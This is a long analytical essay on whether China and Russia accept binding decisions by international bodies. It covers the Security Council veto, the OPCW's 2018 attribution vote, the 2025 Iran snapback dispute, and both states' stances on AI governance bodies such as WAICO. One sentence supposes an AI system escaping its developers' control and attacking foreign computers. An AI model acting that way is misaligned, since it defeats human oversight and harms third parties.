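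Finally, a state can leave the Montreal Protocol or MARPOL on a year's notice once it has been a member for several years. Leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests. The health regulations have no general exit clause for WHO members, but a government can refuse each amendment. China and Russia have not left any of the four. Leaving the Montreal Protocol would be costly because its parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it.

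## The veto, and decisions both states call void

China and Russia could withdraw from the ozone treaty or MARPOL if they found a new rule intolerable. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and it gives the Security Council a wider power to change states' duties than any of the technical treaties gives its members. Yet both governments defend the Council's authority more firmly than that of any other international body.

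Under Article 25 of the Charter, all 193 UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Only 15 of them sit on the Council, so it can bind 178 states that had no vote. In September 2001, for instance, the Council ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, and no parliament had to ratify the order. China and Russia both voted for it.

### What the veto protects

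A Security Council decision needs nine votes. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, those votes must include all five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) unless the decision is procedural. In practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto, so a permanent member must vote against a draft to block it.

China and Russia therefore accept that the Security Council can change every state's duties, provided it cannot change theirs against their will. Most states have only consented in advance to the Council's decisions, but a permanent member can veto each new duty when the draft comes to a vote, which is close to consenting each time.

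A permanent member's veto can only block new resolutions. Repealing a resolution that has no end date takes nine votes and no veto from any of the other four permanent members. In December 2017 China and Russia voted for a resolution that required all states to send North Korean workers home within two years. Russia has since grown much closer to North Korea, but it cannot cancel the sanctions alone. A measure that expires unless the Council renews it is much easier to end, because one veto can block the renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN experts who monitored the North Korean sanctions, which ended their work but left the sanctions in force.

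### The chemical weapons vote of 2018

Russia has no veto in the conference of member states that oversees the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate in The Hague. This mattered after a series of chemical attacks in Syria, Russia's ally.

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and Chinese support, created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify the attackers. Its investigators blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks, including one with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in late 2017. The OPCW's own investigators could still determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had used them.

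Britain and its allies took the question to a special session of the conference, which gave the OPCW that task on 27 June 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records a roll call of 82 states in favour and 24 against. China and Russia voted no, as did India, South Africa, the Philippines and Vietnam, so the opposition extended well beyond Syria's close friends. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, or 71 out of 106. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 26 abstentions. If these had counted as votes, the proposal would have needed 88 votes in favour and failed.

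The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, has two main parts. In Syria, the secretariat must identify the perpetrators whenever OPCW investigators find that a chemical attack likely took place, whether or not the Syrian government agrees. Elsewhere, the organisation may help identify perpetrators if the state where the attack happened asks.

### Whether the conference had the power

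The Russian Foreign Ministry argued in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that no OPCW organ had a mandate to attribute responsibility. It said the parties could create such a mandate only by amending the convention, because a decision of the conference could not impose commitments that states had not accepted on joining. Russia could have blocked such an amendment alone, so this argument would have given it a veto that it lacked in the conference.

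The decision's sponsors relied on Article VIII of the convention, which lets the conference decide any matter within the convention's scope and review compliance. They also had a more specific basis in the convention's verification annex, which already requires investigators to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons used. The decision closely follows this wording in directing the secretariat to identify perpetrators by "identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

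Russia's objection has some substance, because passing on evidence found during an investigation is a smaller task than setting out to identify a culprit. Its complaint about new commitments is weaker, because the decision gave work to the secretariat and did not change the ban on chemical weapons. The main new burden on most members was a share of the cost. The sponsors could also invoke the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion on implied powers, since a ban on using a weapon is hard to enforce without ever identifying who used it.

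Russia also argued that the conference had intruded on the Security Council. In its view, only the Council may coerce states, and attribution is a major element of coercion. The sponsors acknowledged in the text that the Council has "primary responsibility" for peace and security. But the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that this responsibility is not exclusive, and the convention requires the conference to refer grave cases to the General Assembly as well as to the Council. A finding of guilt also does not punish anyone. Russia's stronger point was that such a finding is often the first step towards sanctions, and that Russia could block one only in the Security Council.

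### What Russia and China did about the new team

Before the vote, Russia and China submitted a rival draft on strengthening the OPCW, then withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi. They also supported five amendments to the British text, all of which the conference rejected. That November they proposed a working group to reconsider the decision, but lost that vote too. The conference then voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included money for the new team.

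Russia refused to recognise the team and said it would not pay its share of the cost, but it kept contributing to the rest of the budget. China also rejected the team's legitimacy but does not appear to have withheld money. Both states stayed in the convention and kept accepting routine inspections, and in 2019 both joined the consensus that added Novichok agents to the convention's schedules. China has its own reasons to keep the OPCW working, since the organisation verifies Japan's destruction of the chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

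The team continued its work despite their opposition, and in 2020 it reported that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council then voted to adopt a decision condemning Syria, according to HSToday, an American security news site. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with China and Russia voting against. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in an election in November 2023.

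### How snapback reversed the veto

The snapback clause differs from the OPCW vote because Russia and China had explicitly agreed to give up the protection of their vetoes. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a deal with China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. In return, the Security Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese votes if Iran broke the deal.

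The Council endorsed the deal and created the mechanism in resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure has four steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
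2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. If the Council adopts the draft, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If it does not, the old sanctions resolutions apply again once the 30 days are over.

Normally a permanent member can prevent sanctions by vetoing the draft resolution that would impose them. Under resolution 2231 the Council had to pass a draft to keep the sanctions from returning, so the United States, Britain or France could restore them by vetoing it. A Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped to restore them.

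China and Russia rarely give advance consent on security matters, and here they gave it within narrow limits. The clause concerned one country and could restore only six resolutions, all of which both states had voted for. It was to expire with the rest of resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025 unless a state used it first. Under another paragraph, the deal's provisions set no precedent for other states.

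Neither government complained about the clause when the Council adopted it. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, praised the "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, urged all sides to carry out the agreement even if differences arose.

### The attempt of 2020 and the notice of 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions on Iran, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the agreed limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the attempt failed. The European governments thus accepted that a state can lose its right to use snapback, although the reason they gave was that the United States had left the deal.

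Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation in New York, they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's monthly presidency in October. The draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted won four votes on 19 September, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against. That was too few to pass even without a Western veto.

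China and Russia also proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more talks. Prothom Alo's *Iran sanctions look set to return as last-ditch UN push fails* (2025) reported that the draft failed on 26 September, also by four votes to nine. The sanctions returned the next day, and the UN Secretariat notified all member states.

### Why Russia and China call it invalid

Russia and China do not dispute that the Council can bind them. They argue that the European notice was invalid, so it never started the 30-day period and the Council's vote had no legal effect.

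China and Russia argue that the three European governments skipped a compulsory procedural step. Paragraph 36 of the nuclear deal sends disputes to a Joint Commission of the participants before anyone goes to the Security Council. In *Letter dated 29 August 2025*, Russia's deputy ambassador, Polyanskiy (2025), passed on a Foreign Ministry statement that the commission had never met to consider the complaint the Europeans made in January 2020. The ministry called the clause "unique" and complex, and accused the Europeans of claiming a right to interpret it as they pleased.

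The other argument is that the Europeans had lost the right to complain. They had kept some of their sanctions on Iran after October 2023, when the deal required those sanctions to end, and had gone along with American ones. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Joint letter by the foreign ministers of Iran China and Russia* (2025) summarises the three ministers' argument that states in material breach cannot rely on the deal's remedies. The ministers described Iran's own violations as a response to the American withdrawal and concluded that the Council must treat the notice as "null and void".

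On 18 October 2025 the UN ambassadors of China, Iran and Russia concluded that, because there had been no valid snapback, all of resolution 2231 had ended that day as originally scheduled. They wrote that the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue had ended with it (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*).

### How the Europeans replied

Britain, France and Germany replied in the *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (UN Security Council, 2025). They wrote that they had started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had acknowledged this the same day. They also wrote that they had spent years negotiating with Iran and had offered in July 2025 to extend the deadline. In their view, the Russian and Chinese position contradicts Article 25.

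At the Council meeting on 19 September, Britain had argued more simply that the clause requires only a participant's notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

The text of resolution 2231 mostly supports the British reading. Paragraph 11 refers to what the notifying state "believes", and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures first. The nuclear deal is less helpful to the Europeans. Under the deal, a complaint to the Council should describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. It is doubtful that the Europeans had exhausted it, because the coordinator extended the timetable in 2020 and the procedure never formally ended. However, a duty to describe good-faith efforts is weaker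 than a duty to complete every stage.

The argument about lost rights has some basis in international law, which recognises that a state cannot always benefit from an agreement it has broken. But resolution 2231 does not require a state to have kept the agreement before it can give notice. If it did, a participant could disable the clause by accusing others of a breach, which would be easy because most long agreements produce complaints on every side.

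### What each side has done since

British and French officials treat the sanctions as law, while Russian and Chinese officials consider them no longer in force. Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that the sanctions were fully in force and binding on every member, according to MacIntosh's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*.

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have stopped the UN from supervising them, as some analysts had expected, according to Security Council Report in September 2025. The restored resolutions provided for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report violations. The committee needs a chair, and the Council's members had not agreed on one more than nine months into 2026. China and Russia also rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April, diplomats told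 The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Renewing the panel's mandate then required an ordinary resolution, which both states vetoed on 17 September 2026.

| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sanctions lifted, 19 September 2025 | 4 | 9 | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| Extend resolution 2231, 26 September 2025 | 4 | 9 | Failed |
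| Renew the expert panel, 17 September 2026 | 11 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| Hold a meeting on Iran, 27 October 2026 | 11 | 2 | Carried, because no veto applies to procedure |

The last vote came after the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, decided to refer Iran to the Council. Al-Ahed, a Lebanese news site linked to Hezbollah, reported the result, citing Iran's state news agency.

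The United States has accused Russia of more than obstruction. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). If so, Russia has acted as though the restored ban on such arms did not exist. Waltz said the United States would work towards an independent panel outside the Council's control. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, promised to keep opposing what he called an unlawful course.

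### Procedure, use or result

Russia and China might object to binding procedures as such, to the way other states used these two procedures, or to the results. One dispute involved an ally of Russia and the other a partner of both countries, so their legal arguments also served their interests. Some of the evidence can still distinguish between these explanations.

Russia disputed the European use of the dispute procedure in January 2020, more than five years before snapback, so it did not invent the argument in 2025 to escape a vote it was about to lose. This timing is one indication that Russia objected to how the Europeans used the clause.

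The Europeans could have fixed the problem of the missing Joint Commission meeting by asking for one and giving notice again. But the three foreign ministers also wrote that nobody could invoke the dispute procedure against Iran until the effects of the American withdrawal had been addressed. The Europeans could not reverse that withdrawal, so no step of theirs would have met this condition, which suggests that Russia and China mainly opposed the return of the sanctions.

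Little in the record suggests that China and Russia objected to the clause itself. They voted for resolution 2231, which contained it, and later proposed extending the resolution for six months. Their complaint in 2018 was closer to a procedural objection, because Russia denied that any majority in the conference could give the OPCW this task. But Russia had been more flexible about procedure in 2013, when it helped arrange the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council then approved inspections in Syria that went beyond the convention's usual rules, without an amendment. However, Syria had agreed to the inspections, and the Security Council endorsed the plan, so Russia could have stopped it with its veto.

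Asking for a neutral ruling would be better evidence of a sincere legal objection than anything either state has done so far. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, and no state can veto the request. Neither Russia nor China appears to have sought an opinion on the OPCW's powers or on snapback. As with the South China Sea award, they have treated their own judgement of validity as final. Western governments have not sought an opinion on snapback either, but they have less reason to, since the UN Secretariat already applies their reading.

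The most informative case would be one where Russia or China rejected a result it liked because of how other states had reached it, but neither dispute is such a case.

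## What Russia and China say about international AI bodies

No international body can yet make binding decisions on AI for China or Russia, so neither government has had to obey or refuse such a decision, as each has over chemical weapons and Iran. The evidence therefore comes from their statements and votes at the United Nations and from the one AI organisation both have joined, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Both governments treat the consent of states as central, but China has been more open than Russia to new institutions, and Russia takes a harder line on military AI than on civilian AI.

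### Russia on AI in general

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia's reply, *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*, said, "We oppose the formation of supra-national oversight bodies in the field of AI." It also rejected applying any state's AI rules outside that state's territory. American controls on chip exports are an obvious target of this objection, since they cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

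This objection covers civilian AI. Polyanskiy raised it while discussing how governments should regulate private developers. He said developers' codes of conduct must comply with the law of the country where they operate. He was open to universal agreements, but only if sovereign states reached them in an equal dialogue that considered "all the legitimate interests and concerns" of those negotiating.

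He did not define "supra-national". If he used the word in its usual sense, Russia could still accept a body that decides by consensus or only gives advice. If he meant any international supervision, Russia would also reject an inspectorate that every state had agreed to admit. Russia's later conduct does not settle the question, because the AI bodies it has since supported do not appear to supervise anyone.

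The objection also seems to go beyond Russia's usual wish for a veto. Russia could have vetoed any AI body that the Security Council tried to create, yet Polyanskiy doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. He told members that he had asked an AI system whether the technology threatened international peace, and he read out an answer that listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible dangers. He then claimed that the system agreed with him that a general link between AI and threats to peace was "far-fetched", which is hard to reconcile with that answer.

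Polyanskiy gave two more serious reasons for caution. He said the technology was at an early stage, and experts might need more than a year to establish the risks. He also argued that the main danger came from Western developers, and accused American intelligence services of interfering in the largest technology companies. This second reason may explain why Russia did not welcome a regulator whose rules would at first have applied mostly to the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models. Russia seems to expect that the leading AI states would run such a regulator and write rules to suit themselves.

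Russia offered a code of ethics written by its own technology companies as an example of what it preferred. The code creates no legal obligations and is open to foreign organisations. Russia has since added binding rules at home. A federal law on AI has applied since 1 September 2026, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants.

Russia has supported non-binding UN work on civilian AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. China and Russia both voted in favour when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva that July. Klerk.ru lists it, along with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and the Association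 of Southeast Asian Nations, among the forums where Russia promotes its own approach to AI governance.

China and Russia have also made joint statements on AI in smaller groups. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. The SCO's declaration on AI, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, commits nine leaders to equality, consultation and respect for diverse civilisations. India, an SCO member, is not among the nine. Neither text creates legal duties, so they don't show how China and Russia would treat a body that could impose them.

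### Russia on military AI

Russia's more detailed texts concern only military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, asking states for their views on AI in the military domain. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against it. Russia still replied, and in its 2025 contribution it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions or bans on weapons that use AI. It argued that international humanitarian law, the rules on how states may fight, already applies in full to such weapons. It also considered it premature to negotiate even "rules of behaviour", which would normally be voluntary.

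The argument from existing law is partly right. A commander who uses an AI system to attack civilians breaks the same rules as one who uses artillery. But humanitarian law provides little guidance on how a state should test an AI system before using it, and it gives no outside body a right to check. Russia itself wants states to agree first on how the existing rules apply, which suggests that the rules are not yet clear enough to be sufficient on their own.

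In a June 2026 working paper, Russia accepted multilateral discussion of military AI on the condition that it be intergovernmental, include all states and proceed by consensus, with companies and campaign groups limited to an advisory role. Russia prefers two existing forums. One is the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member and makes recommendations. The other is the group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines. Russia opposed creating a new UN working group, partly because of the cost.

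Russia holds that states should exchange information on military AI "exclusively on a voluntary basis". It relies on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Russia pointed out that the article does not specify how to conduct the review or require states to share the results, though they may exchange good practices if they wish. Russia also rejected a proposal for international help to ensure that private companies complied with international law, because it considers this a matter for each government.

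States that join the same protocol may accept in advance that an international commission can investigate alleged violations. Russia had already revoked its acceptance in 2019, citing the risk that other states would abuse the commission for political purposes.

In the working paper, Russia wants states to avoid creating "arbitrary international oversight", the phrase that bears most directly on an AI inspectorate. Oversight that every state had agreed to would arguably not be arbitrary, so the phrase alone does not rule out inspection. The rest of the paper comes close to ruling it out for military AI, since inspections that a state can decline at any time would not verify much. Russia has accepted intrusive checks on other weapons. The New START treaty with the United States allowed on-site inspections of nuclear forces until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but those inspections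 were bilateral and reciprocal.

The demand for consensus also affects what states can discuss. The Russian Federation argued that the agenda should draw only on texts that all states support. It said that the Pact for the Future and three General Assembly resolutions, including 79/239, for example, do not qualify because a number of countries voted against them or distanced themselves from them. Russia was one of those countries in each case. Under this rule, a state that is outvoted on a resolution could still keep it from becoming the basis for further work.

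In late 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution on military AI, 80/58, which set up informal consultations for 2026. Russia voted against it too, then sent its working paper to the consultations. Similarly, it rejected the OPCW's investigation team but remained a member and kept contributing to the rest of the budget.

Russia has a good argument for consensus. A ban adopted by countries that don't build autonomous weapons, over the objections of those that do, would restrain very few weapons. Russia makes a version of this argument when it complains about discussions that exclude major developers, including itself. Critics usually reply that consensus favours whichever state wants nothing to change. The expert group on autonomous weapons first met in 2017 and agreed on guiding principles in 2019, but it produced no treaty in its first eight years.

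Governments may find it harder to agree on the line between military and civilian AI than on either set of rules. Russia has proposed discussing how to draw a clear distinction, but the same large language model can write software for a bank or help plan an air strike. If a government could exempt a training run from the hypothetical treaty on training runs by declaring it military, it could avoid the treaty whenever it wanted. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by letting inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites.

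### China's official texts

Three months after Russia's representative Polyanskiy opposed AI oversight bodies in the Security Council, Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. In it, China supported discussions within the UN framework to establish an international institution to govern AI.

China's initiative supports discussions about an institution but does not specify its powers or mention binding decisions. It asks developers to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they supply. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. It also proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, but does not specify who would test them.

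China's next general statement was an action plan issued on 26 July at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan, published in full in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential "international public good". It calls for a system to test and evaluate safety risks, shared information about them, and emergency responses. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Its proposals are not binding on anyone, including China.

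These texts and China's position paper of July 2026 repeat the same ideas, chiefly graded risks and common testing. None proposes a threshold based on computing power, provides for foreign inspectors, or describes a body that could change a state's duties. Chinese scientists have been more specific. In October 2023 several of them, including computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in urging governments to require registration of AI models above certain capability levels. The Chinese scientists don't speak for their government, but the statement shows that prominent Chinese experts can support thresholds in public.

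Chinese officials may have left the institution's powers unspecified because they have not decided what they want, or because they prefer an institution with no powers. The first explanation has some support, since Chinese governments often announce a principle years before they work out its legal content, as they did with cyber sovereignty. The second fits the institution that China later founded.

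China has cooperated on AI at the UN but has given up little by doing so. It co-sponsored a non-binding, American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. That July the Assembly adopted a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also by consensus and with American support.

On military AI, China is more willing than Russia to accept new law, at least officially. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition is narrow, covering only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and can expand their own abilities by learning. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would restrict China very little.

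China has also been selective about political commitments. It endorsed the call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the texts that followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña text either. Russia rejects these summits, arguing that a narrow group uses them to write standards for everyone else. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the commitment has no means of verification.

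### WAICO's founding and membership

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Wang Yi signed for China and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in Putin's executive office, signed for Russia. Xi announced the organisation the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

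Five more governments, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. India is not on the list. By November the total was 38. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July. China is the only member that builds models close to the most capable ones, so a limit on advanced training adopted by WAICO today would restrict China and almost nobody else.

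Official sources say the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", but they do not list limiting AI among its functions. SESEC lists three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards and work on interoperability and open-source software.

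WAICO's work on standards could matter even if nothing it adopts is binding. If it published a method for testing medical AI, and a member's health ministry then bought only systems that had passed, a foreign company would have to follow the method to sell to that ministry, although no treaty required it to. The Business Times similarly argues that the organisation does not need authority to shape how countries use AI. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. This kind of influence doesn't require a state to give up legal control, which may be one reason both governments are comfortable with it.

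### Whether WAICO can bind its members

According to SESEC, WAICO's two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. The Chinese, European and post-Soviet summaries omit the Council's voting rule, the legal effect of its decisions, and the procedures for amendment and withdrawal. Those provisions determine whether WAICO can change a member's obligations without fresh consent.

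The way Russia approved the agreement is an indirect clue to whether its government thinks the organisation can bind Russia. In November 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, according to Vesti, a Russian state news service. Klerk.ru reports that the decree, number 1532, took effect on 26 November. In international law, acceptance binds a state as fully as ratification does. But Russia's 1995 treaties law requires parliament to ratify membership of an organisation that can exercise Russian powers or bind Russia, and neither report mentions a vote in parliament.

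If the Russian government applied its own law correctly, it must have concluded that WAICO's Council could do neither of these things. This fits Polyanskiy's objection to supranational oversight, and it would mean that Russia has not consented in advance to any later WAICO rule. The inference holds only if the government read the agreement correctly. The Energy Charter Treaty dispute showed that arbitrators may interpret Russia's commitments more broadly than its Constitutional Court does.

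China used its more formal procedure for approving treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had presented China's early ratification as proof of its commitment. We can infer less about WAICO's powers from this ratification than from the Russian decree, because Chinese law reserves ratification for important agreements whether or not they create a body that can bind China. For example, in 2025 the Standing Committee also ratified the convention founding the Hong Kong-based International Organization for Mediation, which settles disputes only between parties that agree to use it.

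China has also founded an organisation with stronger decision rules. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, can amend most of its founding agreement by a vote of two-thirds of its governors holding three-quarters of the voting power, and the amendment binds members that voted against it. China holds slightly more than a quarter of the votes, so it can block an amendment alone. Russia holds about 6 per cent and cannot, but it joined anyway. Both states thus accepted amendment by majority vote, though on a subject far from national security. If WAICO gives each member one vote, China would have no such veto unless the Council decides by consensus.

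Guo said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, and its early work has fit that description. At its first summit, in Beijing in November 2026, Iranian officials called for fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power and criticised technological restrictions. They also proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, and an Iranian official claimed that some other members liked the idea. The Council could probably create such a department under its power to set up subsidiary bodies, without amending the agreement or giving the organisation any power to bind its members.

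### The United States and the UN

The American government has rejected UN authority over AI more broadly than either China or Russia has. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its scientific panel on AI, which has no power over any state. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

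| Question | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted for | Voted for |
| A new international institution for AI | Rejects centralised control by international bodies | Supports UN discussions about one, and founded WAICO | Opposes "supra-national oversight bodies", but joined WAICO |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Prefers political commitments | Supports banning a narrowly defined class | Sees no need for new bans |

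Kratsios defended the American position partly by appealing to the independence and sovereignty of nations, language that a Chinese or Russian diplomat could have used. The position also serves American interests, because the country with the leading AI companies has the most to lose from an international regulator. But the United States does not object to all verification. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, President Donald Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

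The American refusal makes China's statements harder to interpret. China can support talks on an institution to govern AI at little risk while it expects the United States to block any institution with real powers. If the United States agreed to negotiate, China would have to decide whether to accept inspectors in its own data centres, and its current statements do not show what it would decide. Russia's refusal is easier to take at face value, since Russia gains less goodwill by refusing than China does by supporting talks.

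### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have kept talking about AI. Their officials first met formally on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump and Xi held a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

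The Business Times interprets the announcement as a pragmatic effort to build guardrails around a technological contest. Such a channel limits each side's sovereignty very little, since each government decides what to report and neither can outvote the other. It could still help if an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

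In November, shortly before Trump's expected visit to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. *China calls on US to join Waico organization* (UA.News, citing the *South China Morning Post*) describes WAICO as a perceived competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep AI and chip supply chains secure from China. American membership would make WAICO far more relevant to advanced AI, but the United States voted against an advisory UN panel, so it is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

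An American-Chinese deal to limit AI training would raise a problem for Russia, which has no part in the talks. Russia objects to the summits on military AI because a few states agree on standards there and then present them to the rest of the world as finished. A deal between two countries that was later opened to others would come about in much the same way. China would also have to reconcile the deal with its July 2026 position paper, in which it insisted that no small group of states should take over AI governance.

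## Which designs of an AI body each state could accept

A short argument leads to the conclusion that China and Russia could never join an AI body with power to change its members' obligations:

1. Chinese and Russian doctrine requires a state to consent to every new obligation.
2. A body that can move a training threshold imposes new obligations without that consent.
3. China and Russia must therefore refuse to join such a body.

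The argument that China and Russia could not accept an AI body whose rules can change after they join depends on what counts as consent. If a state must consent to each change, most designs would bind members without their consent, but neither government's doctrine clearly requires consent to each change. If consent given in advance also counts, both doctrines do require consent, but a state that joins has already consented to later changes.

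### What the doctrine demands

The official texts leave room for advance consent, and both governments have given it. Russia's parliament approves an organisation's power to make binding decisions once, when the country joins. China ratified the ozone treaty and founded an investment bank whose members can amend the charter over another member's objection. A strict doctrine requiring fresh consent to each decision would have ruled out all of this.

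The best evidence for the argument is Russia's 2023 statement against "supra-national oversight bodies" for AI. But that was a policy statement, which Moscow could revise without changing a law. Russia also helped found the Eurasian Economic Union, where its officials can be outvoted on some trade rules. Russia therefore probably objects to supranational power over AI, not to advance consent in general.

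A critic could accept this but reply that China and Russia have not honoured their advance consent when the result hurt their interests. China accepted compulsory arbitration, then declared the South China Sea award void. Russia promised to carry out Strasbourg judgments, but its Constitutional Court blocked payment to the Yukos shareholders. Both voted for the snapback clause and later denied that the sanctions on Iran had returned. If a government honours its advance consent only when the results suit it, other governments gain little from that consent.

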